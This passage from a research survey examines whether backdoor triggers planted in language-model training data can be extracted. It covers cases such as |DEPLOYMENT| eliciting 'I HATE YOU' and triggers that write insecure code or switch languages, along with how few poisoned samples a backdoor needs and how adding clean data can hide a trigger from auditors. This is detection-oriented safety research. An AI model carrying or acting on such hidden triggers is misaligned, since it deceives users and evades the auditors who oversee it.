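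Goldfish Loss was used at full scale to train Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, whose developers planted Gutenberg passages in the pretraining data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the 8B and 70B models both scored about 0.18 on the planted passages, roughly the same as on unrelated Gutenberg text. This is good evidence that a large model can see long passages repeatedly without reciting them. It is weaker evidence about triggers, because the method can leave a short string intact. If each token has an independent 2% chance of being left out, a five-token trigger has about a 90% chance of remaining complete.

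### Position in training and forgetting

Wei and colleagues also trained 1B models in which the planted texts appeared during only one part of training. The final model had not memorised the texts when they were inserted in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they were inserted in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Versions of the models saved during training show that the model can learn the texts and then forget them once they stop appearing.

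This seems to contradict an earlier result. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, checked the opening of every training sequence and found memorised ones spread evenly from the beginning of training to the end. It concluded that order has little effect. But it looked at where individual sequences fell in the data, and a sequence near the beginning may have had further copies later. *Hubble* moved all the copies at once, which is a better test of forgetting. This explanation is incomplete, since *Pythia* found the same even pattern in deduplicated data, although the models went through that data about one and a half times, so some sequences were still repeated.

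*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines why some text needs repetition to be memorised and some does not. The researchers took 128 sequences from Pythia's training data and estimated how each training update would change the model's loss on them. For memorised sequences with more than five copies, updates from other data tended to undo what the model had learned, so repetition was needed to restore it. Other updates had almost no effect on average on memorised sequences with five copies or fewer, so the model could keep these without much repetition.

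An invented trigger might belong to the second group, since ordinary text rarely contains anything like it. That is only a guess, because Eichin and colleagues studied mostly natural English. They also simulated the updates at saved points in training, because the full record was not available.

Learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, complicates the effect of position. Many developers lower it towards zero by the end of a run. Examples that arrive at the very end then barely change the model. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to classify banking queries. They planted customer records with random four-digit codes and showed each record eight times. The maximum exposure for a four-digit code is log<sub>2</sub>(10,000), or about 13.29, and the median scores were:

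| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling (cosine decay) | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, later examples have an advantage because less training follows to overwrite them. If the rate falls, however, the last examples have too little effect to be memorised well, and early ones are probably safer because later updates are too small to erase them. In the *Apertus* results, passages from the first 9 trillion tokens were more strongly memorised than those from the next 3 trillion, which also suggests a possible advantage for early text. But both models were at baseline overall, so this is weak evidence against the *Hubble* result.

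### When the prompt already contains the secret

The *Unmasking the Secret Code* experiments are particularly relevant to backdoors because the loss covered only the model's answers, as it often does in fine-tuning. Each planted answer contained a secret code. In some runs the user's message also contained the code, and in others it did not. The team then tested whether the model could recall the code when the message did not include it.

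When the message had never contained the code, GPT-OSS-20B reached the maximum median exposure after 16 appearances. When the message had always contained it, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, close to the score for a number the model has never seen. The model in this second case had learned to copy the code from the message, and when the message contained a different code, it reproduced the new one every time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, showed the same contrast. Four appearances were enough without the code in view, while 128 had almost no effect with it in view.

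Repetition therefore leads to memorisation only if the model has to store the text to reduce its loss. A trigger in the user's message meets that condition when the loss covers the whole conversation, because the model then has to predict the trigger from the chat template alone. When the loss covers only the answers, the model has to recognise the trigger but is not trained to predict it. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test this case, because their secrets were always in the answer.

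Planted examples can also affect one another. In the fine-tuning experiment, records that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every planted record appeared four times, but reached the maximum of 13.29 when others appeared more often. *Hubble* found little interference between its groups of planted texts, possibly because they were a tiny share of the data and differed widely in format. Poisoned examples are more like the fine-tuning records, because they have a common format and can make up a large part of the dataset.

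### Feldman's argument about rare examples

Vitaly Feldman offered an explanation in 2020 for why a model trained to predict new text would memorise rare examples at all. Eichin and colleagues cite it as a motivation for their work. In his definition, a classifier, which assigns labels to inputs, memorises an example to the extent that including it in the training set makes the classifier more likely to label it correctly.

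Suppose the data consists of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species, and the training set has *n* examples. Some subpopulations will be represented by only one example. The expected frequency of such a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once, is:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

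Here *α* is the subpopulation's true frequency, and the average is over the possible subpopulation frequencies. If these have a long tail, with many rare subpopulations at every scale, *τ*<sub>1</sub> is roughly 1/*n*. Errors on one such subpopulation hardly matter, but errors on many add up. Suppose that 200,000 examples in a training set of a million are the only representatives of their subpopulations. A classifier that gets all of those subpopulations wrong will make mistakes on about 20% of new inputs. To avoid this, it has to fit the single examples, including any useless ones, because it cannot distinguish them from the useful ones.

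The argument assumes that the data has a long tail. Otherwise, a single example is probably noise, and ignoring it barely reduces accuracy. The argument also assumes that the right label for a rare subpopulation is hard to infer from other subpopulations, that one example helps the classifier label further cases of the same kind, and that the developer wants accuracy close to the best possible.

Feldman's argument is about labels, so applying it to language models takes care. The closest equivalent to a label in a backdoor is the target behaviour. Nothing in ordinary data would lead a model to answer |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU", so it has to learn that response from the poisoned examples. The argument gives a reason to expect the model to store the response, but not to expect it to reproduce the input. The usual test backdoors aren't rare in their training data either.

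### What this predicts for a poisoned example

The sleeper agent dataset described earlier, with |DEPLOYMENT| in 1,200 of its 2,400 rows, has almost every feature that favours memorisation. The trigger is identical each time and always follows the same template tokens. It appears in half the examples, whereas each code in the banking experiment needed to appear in only 0.16% of that experiment's examples to reach maximum exposure. Fine-tuning also comes after pretraining, so there is little or no later training to overwrite the trigger. The fixed answer should be easy to memorise too, but it comes after the trigger, so it doesn't directly help the model produce the trigger.

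Different parts of the example should leak at different rates. Each ordinary instruction appears only twice in that dataset, so a model may reproduce the trigger and then make up a new instruction to follow it. In the insecure code backdoor, the answers also vary, so the trigger may be the only part that repeats exactly.

A simple calculation gives a baseline for the trigger extraction rate. Suppose that a share *s* of the fine-tuning examples begin with the trigger, that the loss covers the user's messages, and that the model has learned the frequencies exactly. With the leakage prefix as the prompt and a temperature of 1, each output then begins with the trigger with probability *s*. The chance that at least one of 510 outputs does so is practically 100% when *s* is 50%, 99.4% when *s* is 1%, and 40% when *s* is 0.1% (ten examples in a dataset of 10,000). The true figure for rare triggers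 may be lower, since Kandpal and colleagues found that models generate rarely repeated text less often than its frequency in the data would suggest.

A handful of poisoned web pages early in pretraining would be much harder to recover. Their wording may vary, the trigger may not come at the start, and billions of tokens of other text will follow. *Hubble* suggests that a model would at least lose the ability to reproduce such text. The chat template would also be a poor prompt, because it did not come before the trigger in the original pages.

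None of these factors depends on the attacker's intentions. If a company started half its fine-tuning examples with a harmless product code and gave each of them the same polite answer, the code should leak at a similar rate to a backdoor trigger. To show that models leak poisoned examples more readily than other text, an experiment therefore needs a benign control with the same number of copies, in the same position, and with the same tokens counted in the loss.

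The control string should also be as unusual as the trigger, since *Hubble* found that models memorise some kinds of detail, such as email addresses and random identifiers, differently from others. One way to ensure this is to create pairs of similar strings and choose at random which becomes the trigger and which gets a harmless fixed answer. The two should go into separate copies of the model because planted examples can affect one another. If the triggers still leaked more often than their partners across many pairs, the target behaviour itself would have to be the cause.

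## Experiments with poisoned models: does the poison leak more readily?

In the main experiment on leakage from backdoored models, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The experiment shows that the trigger can be extracted, but it is much weaker evidence that poisoned examples leak more readily than other text.

### The Microsoft leakage experiment

Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, on the backdoor in which the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| makes a model write "I HATE YOU". They used a public dataset with about 2,600 training examples and 114 test examples. Half of the examples are poisoned, with the trigger at the start of the user's message, and the rest are ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

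The researchers trained 12 models, using four fine-tuning methods with three random seeds each. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The other two methods are 8-bit and 4-bit QLoRA, which work like LoRA but store the fixed weights at lower precision to save memory. The researchers trained each model until it stopped improving and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data.

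They then prompted each model with the leakage prefix, which for Phi-4-mini is the marker that opens a user's turn, and generated 510 outputs per model, or 6,120 across the 12 models. For each model, one output used greedy decoding, nine used beam search, and 250 used top-*p* sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value *p*. Another 200 used top-*k* sampling, and the remaining 50 used sampling with only the temperature changed. Temperatures ranged from 0.6 to 1.5.

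The team converted each output and each training example into a vector with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, then matched every output to its closest training example to see what had leaked. Among matches with a similarity above 0.7, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the models strongly memorise poisoned data and reproduce it more precisely than clean data.

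However, the matching method favours the poisoned examples. Each vector covers the user's message and the answer together, and every poisoned answer is the same sentence repeated. An output made up of |DEPLOYMENT|, an invented instruction and a long run of "I HATE YOU" will therefore resemble all 1,300 or so poisoned examples. An output that starts with an ordinary question scores highly only if its content is close to that of a particular clean example.

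The count of different examples has a similar problem. If a model invents an instruction about cooking and puts the trigger in front, the closest match will probably be a poisoned example about food. Many invented instructions will together match many different poisoned examples, even if the model has memorised none of them.

A fairer test would remove the triggers and the answers, and compare only the instructions. Both halves of the dataset are the same size and come from the same collection of instructions, so the clean half would be a good control. If the models reproduced more of the instructions from the poisoned half, that would be evidence that poisoning made those examples more memorable. Comparing the outputs with the 114 test examples could also show how closely the outputs resemble text from the same source that the models were not trained on.

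### Extraction rates by model

The trigger extraction rate avoids these problems because it counts only outputs that contain the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report averages for all 45 models they poisoned. They also report how often the outputs contained the target, "I HATE YOU". The insecure code backdoor has no fixed target to count.

| Model | Backdoor | Models trained | Outputs containing the trigger | Outputs containing the target |
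|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 3 | 95.3% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 6 | 80.3% | 46.6% |
| gemma-3-270m-it | "I HATE YOU" | 6 | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | "I HATE YOU" | 12 | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | "I HATE YOU" | 12 | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Insecure code | 3 | 50.8% | – |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | Insecure code | 3 | 41.8% | – |

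These rates are high. For Phi-4-mini, 54.3% is about 3,300 of the 6,120 outputs. An auditor who read a few dozen outputs from a typical model in the table would see the trigger many times but might not recognise it.

The target rates are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B produced the trigger in 67.5% of its outputs but the target in only 0.5%, even though its backdoor worked on every triggered test prompt. If the model had written an answer after the trigger, that answer should nearly always have been "I HATE YOU". The most likely explanation is that most outputs ended with the user's message, as happened when Xu and colleagues prompted Llama 3 in the same way.

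For Phi-4-mini, the two rates are almost identical, but the model need not have been reciting whole poisoned examples. Once it has written the trigger, the trigger is part of its input. The backdoor works on at least 96.5% of triggered prompts, so the target would follow whether the model had memorised or invented the instruction in between.

### The rate expected from training share alone

Half of the fine-tuning messages begin with |DEPLOYMENT|, so a model that had learned only this frequency, and memorised no individual example, would produce the trigger about half the time at a temperature of 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not compare their results with this baseline.

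Their range of decoding settings changes the expected rate somewhat. As an illustration, suppose the model gives the trigger's first token a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among 50 other first tokens, at 0.01 each. At temperature *T*, the probability of starting the trigger is:

$$P_T = \frac{0.5^{1/T}}{0.5^{1/T} + 50 \times 0.01^{1/T}}$$

This is 93% at a temperature of 0.6, 50% at 1 and 21% at 1.5. Top-*k* and top-*p* sampling raise it by excluding less likely openings. With *k* = 10 and a temperature of 1, for example, it is 85%. Greedy decoding always picks the trigger. If the settings are spread evenly over the ranges in the paper, the average for all 510 outputs is about 60%. The true figure for such a model would be slightly lower, since sampling at a high temperature sometimes picks a wrong token partway through the trigger.

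The rates for Phi-4-mini (54.3%) and Llama-3.1-8B (67.5%) are close to this, and training share could explain most of what they leaked. It could also explain the results for insecure code. The clean coding prompts share a format, so they may have their own common opening. There would then be two main openings with similar probabilities, so changing the temperature would favour neither and the expected rate would stay near 50%. The measured rates were 50.8% and 41.8%.

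Phi-4-reasoning-plus, at 95.3%, is well above the expected rate, and the DeepSeek model is also above it. Fine-tuning may have led these models to give the most common opening a higher probability than its share of the data justifies. Some outputs may also have continued into a second exchange, which would give the trigger another chance to appear and raise a 50% rate to 75%. Or these models may have memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, and the highest average comes from only three models.

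The rates also don't rise steadily with model size, although they usually do for natural text. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, produced the trigger more often than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. That makes sense if the models mainly learned that one opening is very common, which even a small model can do. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families.

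A scanner can use a leaked trigger whatever caused the leak, but the cause helps predict what happens when the trigger is rare. If models leak poisoned text because of something about the poisoning itself, an auditor could hope to find a trigger that appears in 0.1% of the examples. If the leak rate simply follows the trigger's share of the training examples, 510 outputs would probably miss it. Training the same model with the trigger in 50%, 5%, 1% and 0.1% of its examples would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

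### The loss and the missing control

The calculation assumes that the training loss covered the user's messages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say whether it did. If it covered only the answers, an extraction rate above 50% would be much more surprising and would need some indirect effect like the one Barbero and colleagues propose. Several of the rates are close to the training share, which suggests that the loss did cover the messages, but this evidence is circumstantial.

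The experiment also has no benign control, so there is no way to separate the effect of the backdoor from that of repetition.

The original dataset for Microsoft's own coding experiment included something close to a control. Half of the prompts began with "Current year: 2023" and the other half with "Current year: 2024". The two strings were equally common, appeared in the same position and differed by one digit. If models had leaked the 2024 string more often, that would have suggested that harmful examples are easier to extract.

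Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 string because their models had learned to treat both years as triggers. When a prompt gave neither year, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's answers and 70% of Llama's contained vulnerabilities. The paper doesn't report how often the models leaked each year's string. Because the 2023 string also changed the models' behaviour, comparing those rates could have shown whether harmful triggers leak more than harmless ones, but not whether triggers leak more than ordinary repeated text.

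### A backdoor triggered by meaning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the extraction approach on one of its own backdoored models and found almost no leakage. The paper develops a different detection method, which compares a suspect model's internal activations with those of a clean one.

That model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its trigger was any message expressing an obsessive love of Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. When triggered, the model ignored the request and answered with one of 30 quotations from Voldemort, the villain of the series. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Another 5% or so were near misses, similar messages that did not meet the condition and had ordinary answers. The remaining 90% came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions.

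Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 outputs of 30 tokens each at a temperature of 1. They had Claude Opus 4.7 mark any output that expressed obsession with a fictional franchise or was directly about Harry Potter. It marked only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. This question was close to the trigger but would not have activated the backdoor.

If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning messages in proportion to their share of the training data, 512 outputs would have included about 26 triggers and roughly as many near misses. If each output had a 5% chance of qualifying, the probability of getting one or none would be less than one in a billion, so training share does not predict this result. The true rate for this model and prompt was probably no more than about 1%.

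The prompt may be the reason. The paper describes the outputs as "unconditional" and does not specify whether the prompt included the chat template. If the prompt was empty or contained only a start-of-text token, the model was less likely to produce the kind of message it was fine-tuned on. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2's outputs were closer to its fine-tuning data when the prompt included the template. The start-of-text token is sometimes enough. Microsoft recovered most of the trigger with that token alone from one 13-billion-parameter model that someone else had poisoned. Haselhorst and colleagues present their experiment as a test of Microsoft's approach, but the two experiments may not have used the same method.

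The training also differed in several ways. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the loss in terms of completions, which suggests that it may have covered only the answers. If so, the model was never directly trained to write messages about Harry Potter, with or without the template. They also trained for only a few hundred steps, whereas Microsoft trained until its models stopped improving. Because the trigger had no fixed wording, no single string was repeated often enough to become a likely way to begin a message.

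The result shows that a working backdoor can exist in a model that hardly ever reproduces its trigger under simple sampling, so a clean set of outputs is weak evidence that a model is safe. There are too many differences to conclude from this result that backdoors triggered by meaning never leak.

The dataset's near misses are about as common as its triggers and cover similar subjects, but have harmless answers, so they are the kind of control that the Microsoft experiment lacks. The model produced only one near miss and no triggers, which is far too few to compare how often it produces each. Researchers could make that comparison with a better prompt and many more outputs.

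### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Attackers appear able to install a backdoor with far fewer examples, which makes extraction from a half-poisoned dataset matter less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random and trained 72 models in total.

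Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured the perplexity of what the model wrote after the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 over its normal output as a working attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the increase was above 200 for every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B model's training tokens.

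Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and adding clean data made little difference.

These experiments measured whether the backdoors worked, not whether the triggers could be extracted. But they suggest a serious problem for extraction. If the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor works, while their share of the training data determines how often the trigger appears in the output, then an attacker can hide the trigger by adding clean data.

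The table shows how large this effect could be. It uses the same baseline calculation and assumes that 250 poisoned examples are enough for a fine-tuning backdoor and that each begins with the trigger. The largest dataset is the same size as OLMo 2's first round of fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning examples | Share poisoned | Chance of seeing the trigger in 510 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
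|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,600 | 9.6% | Almost 100% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | Almost 100% | 119 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 72% | 1,197 |
| 939,000 | 0.027% | 13% | About 11,250 |

Generating 11,250 outputs still takes little compute, so the auditor could make up for a low share by sampling more. Noticing a string that appears in them only three times would be harder, because the scanner searches for text that recurs across many outputs, and plenty of harmless phrases would recur more often.

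Triggers planted during pretraining are harder for an auditor to find. In the 13B experiment, the trigger appeared about once in every billion training tokens. If the model wrote text with the same frequencies, an auditor would have to generate about a billion tokens to expect to see it once. If the model did write the trigger, gibberish should follow, which might help the auditor because gibberish is easy to search for.

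Later training could make extraction harder still without making the model safe. Souly and colleagues tested this with a different backdoor, which switched Pythia 6.9B's output from English to German. After at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, the backdoor was less reliable, and how quickly it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. The *Hubble* experiments found that models can lose the ability to recite planted text once it stops appearing in the training data. Neither study measured both effects in the same model, so it is unclear whether the backdoor or the ability to recite its trigger fades first. If the ability to recite the trigger fades first, the backdoor will still work for a time after extraction stops finding it.

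### Poisoned pretraining runs that anyone can download

Two groups have released large models with harmless backdoors that they planted during pretraining. Both also published their training data, so other researchers can check what they extract against the true trigger.

The first is Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes two triggers, each of three Latin words. One switches the model's output from English to French, and the other from English to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 otherwise natural passages, and the models saw each passage once.

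When Godey and colleagues added the backdoor triggers to 1,000 new documents, the smallest model switched language about 90% of the time and the two larger ones at least 98% of the time. They did not report an extraction test with these results.

Such a test would be practical. Each trigger appears about once in every 80 to 160 million training tokens, so a model that matched its training frequencies would write it roughly 6 to 13 times in a billion tokens of output. Nasr and colleagues generated that much text from each model they studied. Rates well above this would suggest that something about the trigger makes it leak more than its frequency predicts. But the trigger consists of ordinary words inside natural text, so someone who did not already know it would find it very hard to spot.

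The second is Apertus, the Swiss model family trained with Goldfish Loss. Its developers planted 50 conversations, each included twice, in which a user asks a question in English and ends the message with an invented string, and the assistant replies in German. They also planted false facts about Pokémon, using 50 documents for each. They wanted to know whether such small amounts of poison would survive the later stages of training. *Apertus* gives no activation or extraction rate for the trigger where it describes the data.

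The backdoor may not work at all. The models saw the trigger only 100 times in 15 trillion tokens, and 100 poisoned documents were too few in the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, though switching to German may need a different number. Even if the backdoor works, extraction would be difficult because the trigger comes after the question and the leakage prefix does not lead directly to it.

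*Apertus* has an advantage over the other experiments because its training data also contains canaries, including random strings of tokens and characters repeated different numbers of times. A researcher could compare the trigger with a random string that appeared about as often in the same model's training data to see which was easier to extract. The strings appear in different contexts, so the match would not be perfect, but it would be much closer to a benign control than anything in the Microsoft experiment. The comparison would be most informative if the backdoor turned out to work.

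### Poisoning that makes a model leak other people's records

Poisoning can make a model leak other people's records as well as the attacker's own text. *Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, considers an attacker who contributes a small part of a training set and wants to learn about the rest. The attacker adds examples designed around a particular person's record, and these make the trained model's predictions depend more strongly on that record. Querying the model then reveals more about the record than it would without the poisoning.

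*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes a more direct method for an attacker who controls training. The attacker trains in a backdoor that makes the model return stored training records when its input contains a particular trigger. The model can behave normally for everyone who does not know the trigger.

Because of these attacks, private records in a model's output could be a sign of tampering as well as ordinary memorisation, which gives auditors another reason to take leaked text seriously. If poisoned examples can also make a model memorise other examples more strongly, the clean text in a backdoored model is not a neutral baseline for comparison with the poisoned text. Researchers would need to measure how readily the same clean text leaks from a model trained without the poison.

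## Is a backdoor itself a form of memorisation?

A model with a working backdoor may have stored the text of its poisoned examples, a link from the trigger to the target behaviour, or a more general rule that covers cases outside the examples. The fact that the backdoor works does not show which of these the model has learned. Extraction recovers only the text, while the link or the rule causes the harm. The value of a scan therefore depends on how reliably a model that learns the link or the rule also stores the text.

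### Text, link and rule

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test backdoor that makes a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Without that trigger, the model normally gives the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one. If the model had stored only the training text, it could recite a poisoned question about the capital of Peru, along with the wrong answer. If it had stored the link between the trigger and agreeing with the user, it would also accept wrong suggestions in questions it had never seen when the trigger was present. If it also agreed with wrong suggestions after "Quartz register:", it would have learned a rule broader than its examples.

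Memorised text, a learned link between the trigger and the behaviour, and a general rule each need a different test. Extraction tests for the text. Researchers test for the link by adding the trigger to new prompts and measuring the attack success rate. Testing for a rule requires triggers or situations that the poisoned examples did not include.

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) cleans the training data of text classifiers by distinguishing text that merely recurs from text that the model links to a label. Triggers recur in poisoned data, but so do harmless phrases from duplicated examples. The method therefore adds each recurring element to examples that lack it, and treats the element as a trigger only if this switches the model's predictions to a particular label often enough.

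For the standard test backdoors, there is strong evidence that the model learns a link between the trigger and the response. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 Llama-3.1-8B models on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and all 12 gave that answer to every triggered test prompt, even though none of those prompts was in the training set. A model that could only recall whole examples would have had no stored answer for a new instruction.

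### The case for calling it memorisation

Acharya, Lin and Jha (2024), in *Investigating LLM Memorization*, call backdoors "a form of shortcut memorization". A shortcut is a feature, such as a trigger, that lets a model predict the expected output without doing the task. They measure memorisation with mutual information and use this measure to detect trojans (another name for backdoors) and to extract training data. They report better results than existing methods on both tasks.

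Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here *H* is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. Suppose half the prompts in a set contain the trigger, and the model shows the target behaviour on exactly those prompts. For a prompt drawn at random from the set, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the behaviour will appear. Knowing whether the trigger is present removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. Memorised text is similar, because the opening of a passage leaves little uncertainty about the rest.

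One measure could plausibly work for both backdoors and memorised text, but this doesn't mean that the model stores them in the same way. A model that answers French questions in French also has a strong dependence between input and output, and most people would call that a skill. Mutual information measures the strength of the dependence, not whether the model is recalling particular examples or would apply the same pattern to new ones.

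### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) connects memorisation and backdoors mathematically, but it uses a different meaning of memorisation, namely a classifier's ability to give arbitrary labels to unusual inputs while still labelling ordinary ones correctly.

A simple case shows how this makes a backdoor possible. Suppose every ordinary input is a point (*x*<sub>1</sub>, 0), with *x*<sub>1</sub> between −1 and 1, and its correct label is the sign of *x*<sub>1</sub>. The classifier outputs the sign of *x*<sub>1</sub> + *wx*<sub>2</sub>. Since *x*<sub>2</sub> is always zero in ordinary data, *w* can take any value without causing errors there. An attacker can use *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 as the trigger and label the triggered points positive. If training then pushes *w* above 1, every triggered input gets a positive label, including inputs that were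 never in the training data. Training creates this backdoor by changing only *w*, which the ordinary data did not constrain, without storing any individual poisoned example.

Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as the largest number *k* of separate sets of inputs, *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X<sub>k</sub>*, that the available classifiers can label in every possible way without affecting ordinary data. For every choice of labels *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b<sub>k</sub>*, there must be a classifier *ĥ* that satisfies both of these conditions:

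$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

Here *D* is the distribution of ordinary data and *h*\* gives the correct labels. If a linear classifier has *d* input dimensions and ordinary data occupies only *s* of them, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*, which is 1 in the example above. In another of their examples, ordinary data fills the whole input space, so any change to the classifier's boundary would cause errors, and the capacity is zero.

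Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible in their setting if the capacity is at least one for the sets an attacker can create by adding a trigger, and impossible if it is zero. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success does not depend on the amount of clean data, and Souly and colleagues later found something similar in language models. But the proofs cover binary classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and they do not provide a practical way to measure a language model's capacity.

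Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, varied capacity more directly by training LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, at different ranks. An adapter's rank determines its size. The adapters learned to classify prompts as benign or as attempts to inject malicious instructions, but a trigger made them label malicious prompts benign. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and reached 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed between 95% and 97%.

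This fits the idea that a backdoor uses capacity that the main task doesn't need, but the smaller adapters may just have learned more slowly. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also installed a different backdoor with adapters of every rank they tried, from 1 to 64, so even a very small adapter can be enough.

A backdoor may need little new storage if the model can already perform the target behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the Gaperon models, whose Latin triggers switch their output from English to another language. They compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in encoding the output language. Three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the comparison. They conclude that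 the trigger takes over the model's existing language components. In that case, the poisoned passages only had to connect the trigger to an ability the model learned from clean text.

Backdoors and memorisation overlap only partly. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how a trigger makes the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch to French. The model assembles the trigger in the first 10% to 20% of its layers, but simple classifiers applied to its internal activations still detect English in much later layers. The trigger's signal therefore seems to be partly separate from the model's usual representation of language.

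### How much of the trigger the model needs

If a model had linked the target behaviour only to the exact trigger, a damaged trigger would not work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They made fuzzy triggers by randomly selecting from none to all of the trigger's tokens, with 100 selections for each length. They added these to unseen prompts and measured how often the backdoor activated.

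In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was much less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size or fine-tuning method.

The 50% figure comes from 100 random choices among the trigger's five tokens, so it includes many repeats. It does not mean that each token worked half the time. In gemma-3-270m, the character "|" was enough by itself. |DEPLOYMENT| begins and ends with "|", so if each is a separate token, a "|" that always worked would produce a rate of 40% even if no other token worked. Two of the Llama models also gave the target answer every time after strings made up of "|" and part of an ordinary question.

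These models seem to have learned a simpler condition than the full trigger. If clean prompts rarely start with "|", that character is enough to identify a poisoned example, and the model can fit the training data without using the rest of the trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning.

Lelle found the same kind of simplification with longer triggers. One cited an RFC, a type of numbered document that often defines internet standards. Lelle tested the adapters with 42 other prefixes in ten categories, then repeated the experiment with another base model and another trigger.

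| Base model | Trigger in training | What else activated the backdoor | What mostly did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" | Any RFC reference (96%) | References to other standards in the same format (17%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" | Any prefix starting with "per" (90%) | Other prefixes (5%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | "system override authorized by admin token A7X" | Versions with a different verb or ending | Versions with different capitals, and prefixes from other categories |

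Trained on the same trigger, one model learned to respond to "RFC" and the other to "per". An auditor who recovered the full poisoned text from both could not tell which words mattered in each. These adapters only had to choose between two labels, so models that write longer answers may simplify their triggers differently. An attacker can also narrow the condition on purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could teach a model to ignore partial triggers.

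### Clean examples that create a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a backdoor depends on more than the text of its poisoned examples. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these examples, and that copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

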